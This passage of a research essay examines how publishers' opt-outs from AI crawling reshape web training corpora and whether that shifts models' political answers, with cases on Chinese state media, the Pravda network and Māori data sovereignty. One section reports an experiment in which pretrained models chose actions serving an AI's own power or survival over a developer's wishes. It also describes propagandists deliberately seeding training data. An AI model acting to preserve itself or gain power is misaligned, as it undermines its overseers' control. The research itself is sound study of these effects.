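Outlets rated as left-leaning block almost five times as often as those rated right-leaning, so by this measure a corpus that honours opt-outs would shift to the right. Audience data show no such shift, because sites popular with either party block at about the same low rate. By that measure, the corpus would lose a larger share of text from the centre than from either side.

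One reason for the disagreement may be that accuracy and political position overlap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the two ratings separately, so the 4.1% could partly reflect a large number of unreliable outlets on the right. The audience list also contains many sites that are not news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that word pairs unusually common on strongly Democratic sites included "Union" with "Workers", "Grants" with "NIH" (the US medical research agency) and "Student" with "Yale", while those on Republican sites included "Jesus" with "God". They call these sites hyperpartisan, but some of the sites that make up a larger share of the remaining text when centrist sites withdraw are probably run by universities and churches.

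The difference between balanced and partisan sites is new. In September 2022, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences barred CCBot, compared with 3.0% of the others.

It is harder to tell how much the blocking has already changed real corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that partisan domains make up a growing share of FineWeb, but they do not state the total behind these shares. The increases in the paper's discussion, which compares different periods, are also several times larger than the one in its results. They decline to infer that opt-outs caused the change. The growth is consistent with the blocking rates, but the numbers are too unclear to show its size.

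### State broadcasters and propaganda

State media include public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets that a government controls, such as Russia's RT. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb for pages from the websites of outlets in a database that rates state media for independence. The share of these pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in the English crawls of 2013 to 93% by mid-2025.

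The rise came in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady, so opt-outs did not cause that jump. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this second jump to independent outlets opting out. They infer this from the page counts, and changes in how Common Crawl chooses pages might also have contributed. But their explanation is plausible, because a few broadcasters alone could cause such a fall. Outlets from Australia, Britain and Canada, all independent, supplied 18 million of the English pages, and the BBC is among the publishers that have asked Common Crawl to leave them out.

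The 93% figure depends partly on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Under the 2022 ratings, the figure rises from 33% to 82%. The controlled group also includes Al Jazeera, so the label reflects who can give an outlet orders more than how accurate the outlet is.

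State media make up a very small part of English web text, 0.36% of all pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares above shows that controlled outlets rose slightly, from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%. The larger change was that public broadcasters nearly vanished from the crawl, as independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.013%, a drop of 94% (or 86% under the 2022 ratings).

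State media supply a much larger share of web pages in some other languages. Li and colleagues found that they supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. State media supply 7.8% of the pages in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer. The shares are similar in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, but there all of the state media pages come from independent broadcasters. This dependence exists because little else is online in these languages, not because of opt-outs. A single public broadcaster could therefore remove a noticeable part of its language's web text by adding two lines to a file.

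While public broadcasters withdraw their text, some propagandists are trying to get theirs into training data. The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles with the help of AI. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl. It found 37 in data from November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in data from a year later. The network's robots.txt points crawlers to a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

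Each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of one crawl. DFRLab predicts that these articles will almost certainly skew future models on topics that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its tests could not show this. The only suitable model it had, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Archiving a page also doesn't guarantee that a model will be trained on it. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, in 2023, and DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them.

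Chance also affects which text gets collected. A Chinese network called Glassbridge built its websites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so it mostly saved empty pages.

### How Common Crawl passes the gap on

Opt-outs can also affect developers that ignore them. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, confirms that CCBot obeys robots.txt, so a developer that ignores every opt-out but trains on FineWeb still lacks the pages that CCBot skipped. To get them, the developer would have to run its own crawler or obtain the text from someone who had collected it.

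The texts available to a developer therefore depend on whether it crawls the web itself or relies on Common Crawl's archive, as most universities and small companies probably do. Developers that rely on the archive are missing nearly as much news as OpenAI, since about as many reputable sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, as block OpenAI's GPTBot. Common Crawl also keeps a public list of organisations that have asked to be left out. According to Tobitt (2026), *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, the list includes the Guardian, the Financial Times, Reuters and the Associated Press, and one American trade association added more than 900 news websites.

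However, CCBot does not enforce every opt-out. If a site bars only GPTBot, CCBot still saves its pages, leaving each developer that uses Common Crawl to check the site's robots.txt and discard the text. Developers that do this can lose more text than those that don't, but both lose whatever CCBot could not collect.

Skrenta says that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files once it has published them, so it leaves a publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools. In July 2023 the New York Times, which had counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archive, asked Common Crawl to remove its articles. The trade publication PPC Land reports that a later investigation found many of them still there. In June 2026 a US trade body for digital publishers sent Common Crawl a legal letter demanding that it stop collecting protected content from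 the trade body's members and delete what it already holds.

As long as those files stay online, a developer can combine old crawls that contain the major newspapers with new ones that mostly don't. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the tokens FineWeb-Edu took from crawls before 2024 came from pages that their domains had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. A model trained on both old and new crawls might learn about the 2020 US election largely from established newsrooms, and about events in 2026 from sites that still allowed Common Crawl. A developer that also applied today's opt-outs to its old text would lose the earlier reporting.

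### Who decides to opt out

Lawenda's study suggests that platforms and hosting companies, rather than site owners, often make the decision to opt out of AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and compared their robots.txt files with the templates that web companies write for their customers. The share of sites that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia. The default settings of a platform or hosting company accounted for 78% of the opt-outs in Czechia and 71% in Slovakia.

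Nearly all of these opt-outs came from one company, Shoptet, which provides software for online shops. In August or September 2026, it began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search engines but disallows AI training. Lawenda opened a trial shop and found the opt-out selected by default. About 60% of Shoptet's Czech shops have the line. Without it, 0.84% of Czech sites would opt out.

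Lawenda calls this delegated consent, meaning that a company sets the signal for its users. Defaults have a large effect because few people change them. On platforms that refuse AI training by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to turn it on. So whether or not a site opts out, its owner may never have thought about AI training. It is still unclear whether a setting that someone else chose counts as the rightholder's opt-out under EU law.

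The figures for Slovakia are less extreme in a better sample. Lawenda's main lists came from Common Crawl, which misses sites that bar its crawler, often by their owners' deliberate choice. Lawenda therefore also drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. In that sample, 4.30% of working sites had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, and platform defaults accounted for only 30% of the opt-outs. Studies that rely on Common Crawl's data will tend to undercount opt-outs and overstate the share that comes from platforms.

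Premise 2 still holds, because the mix of a corpus depends on which text is removed, regardless of who chose to remove it. But delegated consent makes the mix less predictable. A single company can change the status of thousands of sites in one software update, which could have a large effect on smaller languages. Delegated consent also weakens any claim that compliant corpora reflect what writers want. News is probably less affected than retail, since large publishers tend to list many crawlers by name and revise their lists. In Lawenda's study, popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest, and platform defaults did not explain the difference.

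### What limits the effect

When a newspaper opts out, its reporting remains on other sites that license, quote or copy its stories, and its robots.txt doesn't apply to those sites. It is unclear how much withdrawn news text returns this way, and the closest evidence concerns images. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions extracted from Common Crawl. The dataset gives the address of each image file but not of the page where the image appeared, so a developer has no way to find that page and check whether it had opted out.

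Copies of withdrawn text restore facts to the corpus more reliably than they restore the balance between sources. A partisan site that reprints a Reuters report chooses which report to use and what headline to put on it. The shares of different sources in the corpus therefore stay skewed even if much of the information survives.

Quality filters can counteract these withdrawals by removing the worst of the remaining text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Hugging Face's scoring model to grade samples from each year, testing their expectation that FineWeb might become less educational as good sources withdrew, and found no decline. The share of text good enough for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterward. But that model grades how educational a passage is, so a fluent article from a government news agency may score well. FineWeb's basic filters don't remove state media, since Li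 and colleagues counted state media pages after those filters had run. Developers can block known propaganda sites by name, but they have to keep the list up to date, and DFRLab thinks smaller developers are less likely to filter rigorously.

News is a minority of web text, as critics of the argument can point out, but not a tiny one. Longpre and colleagues estimate that news and periodicals supply 11.5% of the tokens in C4, 16.8% in RefinedWeb and 22.9% in Dolma, with wide margins of error. Their figures also give a rough upper limit on how much early opt-outs reduced the share of news. In April 2024, opt-outs covered 6.6% of RefinedWeb's tokens. If all of those tokens had come from news, its share of the corpus would have fallen from about 17% to 11%. The actual drop must have been smaller, because forums and other sites had also opted out. Since then, however, more publishers have barred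 CCBot.

A small overall share can still matter for a subject few people write about. In January 2023 RT published an article that repeated a false Russian claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved the page at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave Llama the opening of the article, the model produced the rest almost word for word. DFRLab points out that outlets outside Russia had published little on the subject, so a model had little other text to learn from.

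## Whether the mix of text changes what models say

The argument's third premise requires that changing the shares of different sources in a corpus changes the model's answers to ordinary questions, and that the change survives post-training. Evidence that a model has stored a source's text is not enough to show this. A model that can continue an RT article from its opening lines has stored some of RT's text, but it may still not take RT's side when someone asks it a neutral question about Ukraine.

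Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest evidence in *State media control influences large language models*, a Nature paper that reports six studies. They argue that governments that control the press at home already influence foreign companies' chatbots, because those companies train them on text from the web.

### Chinese state media in training data

China's Publicity Department sometimes gives newspapers a script to print. Waight and colleagues took about 530,000 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts and added about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this collection state-coordinated media. They then searched the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public corpus filtered from Common Crawl, for five-word sequences that also appear in the collection.

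About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with a state-coordinated article. That is 41 times the number of Chinese Wikipedia documents in CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Among documents that mention soccer or the weather, the share was about the same as the overall share.

Most of the matching documents shared passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, often on a page that also carried other material. Only 12% came from a known government or news website, so a developer that blocked every official Chinese outlet by name would still collect most of this text.

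Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated media in the models themselves. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media and gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX. The official phrases should have been harder to complete by guessing, even if official language seems formulaic, because their openings had a wider variety of endings in CulturaX than the ordinary ones did.

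### The pretraining experiment

Training a large model several times on different mixes costs too much for most researchers. To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three Chinese corpora:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with the same broad topics, years and lengths as the scripted ones;
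- ordinary web pages of similar length from CulturaX, minus anything that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy and the original model the same brief post-training on about 6,700 mostly English instructions, then asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. For each question, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the retrained model's answer or the original's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the retrained model's answer about half the time.

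After only 6,400 scripted examples, it won almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original Llama said it was. After all 64,000 examples, the model denied it and called China a democratic country.

It is hardly surprising that a model trained on government scripts becomes friendlier to the government. The comparison with the other two corpora is more informative. Both also made the model more favourable, though less so than the scripts did. The two news corpora covered similar topics in the same years, so the gap between them probably comes mostly from how the scripted articles present events. The shift after ordinary web pages suggests that Chinese text in general has some effect, even without passages that match a script. (People write that text under censorship too, so it isn't a neutral baseline.)

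The result held when the team repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. It weakened when they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. Companies do far more post-training than this, so the effect may be smaller in their models. The team also trained the models on the news articles last, and text seen later in training tends to have a stronger effect. The experiment therefore shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but it is a poor guide to the size of the shift in a commercial model.

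### Chinese prompts, English prompts and 37 countries

In the Llama experiment, the scripted articles had their largest effect on questions in Chinese. If commercial models learned from similar articles, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

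With a language model as the judge, the figures for questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The more capable models still showed the difference. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Denmark and Vietnam. The less free a country's press, the more likely the models were to describe its government and leaders more favourably in the local language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the models were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more critical in the local one. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United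 States and China, so these languages don't just produce more favourable answers about every country.

Of the six studies, only the Llama experiment changed what a model trained on, so it is the only direct evidence that training text changes answers. The first two describe what corpora and models contain. The controlled comparisons of Chinese with English vary the language of the question, so they show that language affects the answer but not why. The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Their citizens may praise the government online out of fear or conviction, and developers may do less post-training in their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive but argue that state media control best explains all six.

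The main tests of commercial models ran between late 2023 and early 2025. The paper reports that repeating the tests with the newest models available at publication replicated the results on memorised phrases, on Chinese and English prompts, and on the 37 countries. This makes it less likely that the pattern was a quirk of older models. But the replication did not include the pretraining experiment, so the causal evidence still rests on two small Llama models.

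### Left and right in open corpora

Chinese state media is an extreme case, because thousands of articles repeat the same phrases and promote the same views. Opt-outs mostly change the balance among publishers that don't coordinate. The closest evidence about such publishers is in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025). They sampled English documents from the training data of three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

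Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining corpora, and was 4.46 and 6.28 in the two post-training datasets. Political documents averaged 5.4% of the pretraining samples and about 2.5% of the post-training ones. The labelling method missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

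Ceron and colleagues then compared stances on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and the environment. They scored each dataset on each issue as

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. They scored the models by asking them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, and collected 2,160 answers to each under varied wordings. Across model and dataset pairs, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88. The weakest was Pythia's, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant because the model gave too many invalid answers.

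This fits the premise, but it is weaker evidence than the correlation makes it seem. Each correlation is based on eight issues, and the pretraining corpora have nearly the same profile, with an average correlation of 0.96 among themselves. Falcon's answers would therefore probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. Showing that different text produces different models would require corpora that differ more. Ceron and colleagues themselves call the link associative, not causal.

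The makers of the corpora filtered the web in different ways, yet every corpus leaned the same way on all eight issues. Only the strength of the lean varied, most clearly on foreign and economic policy. Opt-outs may also change the strength of the lean but not its direction. If every political document in OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus came from outlets that withdrew their text at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for left- and right-leaning news sites, the ratio of left- to right-leaning text would fall from 1.77 to about 1.48. Losing neutral outlets, which bar GPTBot far more often than left- or right-leaning ones, would change the mix much more.

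The number of documents from a source may also be a poor guide to its influence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) gave models three articles on the same event, from outlets on the left, centre and right, and had them choose one. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked, so their choices depended partly on the outlets' reputations. But how often an outlet appeared in pretraining data did not explain its rank, and several outlets with high document counts ranked low. Perhaps what other people write about a source matters more than how much the source publishes. If so, a model might still favour the BBC even if the BBC's own pages were no longer in the corpus.

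### Whether the effect survives post-training

The best experiment on this question, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of value. It tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model choose to behave badly. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

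The test put the model in a scenario, such as designing its own successor, and offered it two actions. One was what a responsible developer would want, and the other served the AI's own power or survival. The table shows how often each model chose the second action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
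| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The difference in pretraining text still affected the models' choices afterward. Even with a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI.

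However, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If political text works the same way, more propaganda in the corpus will not necessarily produce a chatbot that repeats more of it. Premise 3 would still hold, since the text would have made a difference, but nobody could predict the direction from the share of each kind of text alone.

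Two studies of more trivial preferences also suggest that pretraining has lasting effects. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed OLMo 3 through its stages of training with 4,442 prompts of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly". After the first stage of post-training, the model always answered the butterfly prompt with the monarch, and did the same for 93% of reworded versions, such as a request for a butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Preferences that survived rewording like this appeared for 9.8% of prompts after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of post-training. Post-training mostly added preferences that depended on the wording, which rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

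*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied human-like errors of judgement by swapping the post-training data of two models that erred in opposite directions. Most of the resulting models still erred in the same direction as the model they started from.

Butterflies and errors of judgement are not values in the relevant sense, and commercial developers can use post-training to override particular stances. But they are unlikely to do that for every subject on which a corpus might be skewed. Vo and colleagues also show that wording can greatly affect the results when researchers test a model. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences survived rewording.

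### Adding text and removing text

Most of these experiments add text, whereas a developer that honours opt-outs removes it. The formula for pretraining uses only each source's share of the text, so it doesn't account for how much text from each source the model can learn from. Suppose a corpus contains 90 independent articles and 10 from state media. The shares would become equal if the government published 80 more articles, or if opt-outs removed 80 of the independent ones. In the first case the model can still learn from all 90 independent articles, but in the second it has only 10.

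The additions in these experiments were also much more concentrated than the removals that opt-outs cause. Scripted news made up all of the text in the last stage of Llama's pretraining. If misinformation sites had supplied 5% of the news in Common Crawl before the opt-outs, the blocking rates for its crawler imply that those sites would now supply about 9%. An experiment that raises the share of one kind of text from almost zero to 100% cannot show the effect of a rise of four percentage points.

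The first documents on a subject may also matter more than later ones. In the Llama experiment, the first 6,400 scripted examples, at most 3.3 million tokens, raised the rate of favourable answers from an expected 50% to almost 80%. The remaining 57,600 could not have added much more than 20 points, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The rate measures how often an answer is more favourable in a comparison, not by how much, so the model could have become more extreme without raising it. Still, if returns do diminish, removing half of a plentiful kind of text should change little.

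Tice and colleagues tested both adding and removing text, which allows a rough comparison. Adding about 1% of text on well-behaved AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 points on the first set of questions and 34 on the second. Removing all the text they could find about AI, roughly nine times as much, lowered it by 14 and 18 points. The comparison is unfair to removal in one way, because the researchers wrote the added documents to influence this behaviour, while the removed ones covered AI in general. But real cases differ in the same way, since a propagandist writes to persuade, while a newspaper that withdraws its whole archive removes articles on every subject.

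Removal should matter most when few sources cover a subject. If a hundred newspapers report an election and half of them opt out, a model can still learn the main facts and arguments from the rest. But if a small language depends on one public broadcaster and that broadcaster opts out, the model has little else to learn from. Waight and colleagues likewise expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot of consistently phrased text in a language that is scarce in training data and that few people speak elsewhere.

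### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would compare the values expressed by a compliant model and an otherwise identical non-compliant one. No published study appears to have done this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who documented the shift in the mix of text, did not test any models and left the effect on political neutrality to future research.

One compliant model is Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. If a website's current robots.txt file barred popular AI crawlers, the developers removed that site from old crawls as well as new ones. *Apertus* (2025) reports that English lost more text than other languages. But comparing Apertus's answers with those of a model such as Llama would not isolate the effect of the opt-outs, because the two models differ in almost every other way.

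The cheapest first step would be to test the political stances of models that already exist. To measure how much complying with opt-outs reduces performance, researchers have trained matched pairs of small models, one with the text that opt-outs exclude and one without it.

A fuller experiment would need three versions of one corpus: the complete text, the text without any site that has opted out, and the text with the same amount removed at random. The third is a control, since a model trained on less text may answer differently simply because it is worse. All the models should train for the same number of tokens and then go through identical post-training, with tests before and after it. Each version also needs several runs, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Tice and colleagues could not afford repeated runs. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on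 an Nvidia H100 chip, so three runs for each of the three versions would take about 180,000 hours, or $360,000 at $2 an hour.

If the second and third groups of models still differed on questions of value after post-training, that would be good evidence of selection among texts. If those two groups agreed but both differed from the first, the cause would be the amount of text, not the mix.

The choice of questions would matter as much as the choice of corpora. An average over familiar American controversies could easily show no difference, because every version of the corpus would contain plenty of text on each side. The test should include recent events, subjects that few outlets cover and languages with few independent publishers. It would also help to know whether a changed answer comes from lost facts or a different slant. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness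 in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses a design that could help. It adapts the same base models to 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia, or to the articles on the same subjects from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Because the subjects match, any difference between the models should come from how the two encyclopedias treat those subjects. Researchers could do something similar with news by pairing each withdrawn article with one on the same event from a site that stayed open.

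## When refusing consent means being left out

People who keep their writing out of training data gain some control over it, but models may then represent them less well. A model might be less accurate about their culture, write their language badly, or give their values less weight in its answers. Each of these losses can happen without the others. A model could write perfect Danish but give poor answers about Danish history, or it could learn that history from English books and repeat their judgments of it. Companies that want people's data tend to warn of all three losses at once.

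### Meta and Europeans' posts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Users could object by filling in a form. The Vienna privacy group noyb complained to 11 national regulators, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. On 14 June Meta announced that it would delay the training at the Irish regulator's request.

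Fratta (2024), writing for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, argued that without such posts, models would not accurately understand "important regional languages, cultures or trending topics". After the pause, Meta added that it could offer only a "second-rate experience" in Europe and so could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, there. Fratta also said that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. If so, Meta had to wait while its competitors kept benefiting from text they had already used.

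The pause lasted almost a year. The Irish regulator asked the board of EU data protection authorities for an opinion, and the board's response in December 2024 set general criteria for judging such training. Meta then announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that training would go ahead, and promised models that understood dialects, "hyper-local knowledge" and each country's humour and sarcasm. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta had changed in the meantime, including longer notice, a simpler objection form and filters on the data. Training began on 27 May 2025, four days after the Cologne court refused to stop it.

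By then, Meta AI had been available in the EU for about two months. Meta called the launch successful, so it could evidently offer Europeans an assistant without training on their posts. Training on the posts may still have improved the assistant, most plausibly with informal language, because people write slang and dialect on social media that newspapers and books seldom print. But neither of Meta's announcements includes a comparison of models trained with and without the posts.

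In Cologne, Meta had to show that no less intrusive alternative would have worked equally well. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the court accepted Meta's account that it had considered alternatives such as artificially generated data and found them less suitable. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, disagreed and told Meta that it had not justified the need for personal data.

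noyb suggested another alternative, which was to ask users for permission. It argued that if 10% of them agreed, Meta would have enough text to learn the EU's languages. It also noted that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had outperformed Meta without access to social media data. The second point is good evidence that a developer can build a capable model without the posts, but it doesn't show that the model would understand Sicilian jokes.

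noyb's own survey makes the 10% look optimistic. It commissioned a poll of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and noyb (2025) reports that only 7% wanted Meta to train on their data. Another 66% actively opposed it, according to MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025). People might respond differently to a specific request with safeguards attached. By noyb's count Meta has about 400 million users in Europe, so even 7% would be 28 million people, which is probably plenty for German or French. Iceland has only about 400,000 inhabitants. If 7% of them agreed, Meta would have posts from at most 28,000 people, and many of those people would rarely post in public.

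Asking permission could also skew the data, because people who volunteer may differ from people who don't. If Meta includes everyone who doesn't object, the posts will represent its users more accurately. But many of these users have made no decision, like the Czech shop owners whose software opted them out by default.

Undecided users have a reason to object early. They can change their mind later, but the Hamburg data protection authority (2025) warns that an objection affects only future training, because nobody can yet remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. In March 2026 the Irish regulator decided one of the 2024 complaints, and noyb lists the case as lost.

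### Why Te Hiku Media built its own models

The right to object to Meta's training belongs to individuals, but Indigenous data sovereignty is the idea that a people also has rights over its data as a group. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, traces the Māori version to the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, which upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, and many Māori now regard data as one too. But the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. A tribe that objects to an AI company's use of its elders' recordings therefore has little to rely on in court.

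Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that the tribes of New Zealand's far north set up more than 30 years ago. Its archive and those of other Māori stations include about 1,000 hours of recordings of native Māori speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* explains that Te Hiku built its own platform for this material because the big global platforms require users to sign over some of their rights.

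To make the archive searchable, Te Hiku needed software that turns Māori speech into text. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, describe how it trained the first version on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech, which it had gathered by asking the community to contribute. A later version handles both Māori and New Zealand English. It has 120 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the large versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The usual measure of such software is the word error rate,

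(S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software gets wrong, leaves out and adds, and N is the number of words the speaker said. On Te Hiku's own test, the rate fell from 27% to 10%.

Te Hiku designed its own test because the standard one, FLEURS, measured the wrong thing. To make FLEURS, translators put Wikipedia sentences into about a hundred languages, and speakers read them aloud. The Māori part has only four speakers, and two of them pronounce the language poorly. The translator used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, for the "heavy" in "heavy traffic". The sentences mention Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. Te Hiku's test includes four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up in homes with little English. As Te Hiku's software got better at understanding them, it scored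 worse on FLEURS. So a developer that relied on FLEURS could report steady progress in Māori while its model got worse at the speech that Te Hiku most wants to preserve.

One reason to want a separate model is that whoever builds it decides which speakers it should understand best. Te Hiku accepted slightly worse results for younger speakers to get better results for elders. A company serving the whole world would have little reason to make that choice.

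Another reason is control over how people use the technology. Te Hiku releases its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. According to Kukutai, anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, for tracking people or for building Māori datasets. Unlike a robots.txt file, the agreement is a contract, and Te Hiku can refuse access to anyone who won't sign. But it binds only those who sign, so it gives Te Hiku no claim against a company that collects Māori speech elsewhere.

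*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that the training data for OpenAI's Whisper included 1,381 hours of Māori from the web. The team behind Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, responded in a post quoted by Willison (2023), questioning who had given OpenAI the right to build a model from Indigenous data and release it openly.

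Te Hiku's refusal has not left the Māori language out of commercial AI. An IEEE Spectrum article republished by Telkom University (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity already write fluent Māori, having learned from text and audio that companies took without permission. They write the standard form that schools teach and national television broadcasts. A community that withholds its recordings therefore gives up less than one might expect, but it may still lose something, because learners who practise with ChatGPT will hear little of their own region's Māori.

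Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, wants tribes to fill that gap themselves. Keegan told Te Ao Māori News (2026) that dialects carry a richness that a general form of Māori often lacks. Keegan and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings of one consenting speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keegan has not released the voice publicly and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three tribes.

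Keegan also hopes that each tribe will eventually own a large language model, which would be far harder to build than a voice. Eight hours of speech can be enough for a voice, but a language model needs a vast amount of text, and Duncan and colleagues put the number of highly proficient Māori speakers at about 71,000 across all tribes. A tribe would probably have to adapt a model that someone else had pretrained mostly on English. The tribe would control who used the adapted model and for what, but some of the original model's tendencies might survive, as they did in the experiments on human-like errors of judgement.

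### Writers who want to be in the data

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that keeping text away from AI developers is a mistake, because people who don't publish openly are removing their facts, values and preferences from future models. Developers collect public text anyway, so a writer can influence every major model just by publishing some writing online. Gwern would pay to be in training corpora, and thinks that early text could have a lasting effect because later models may learn partly from material that earlier ones generate.

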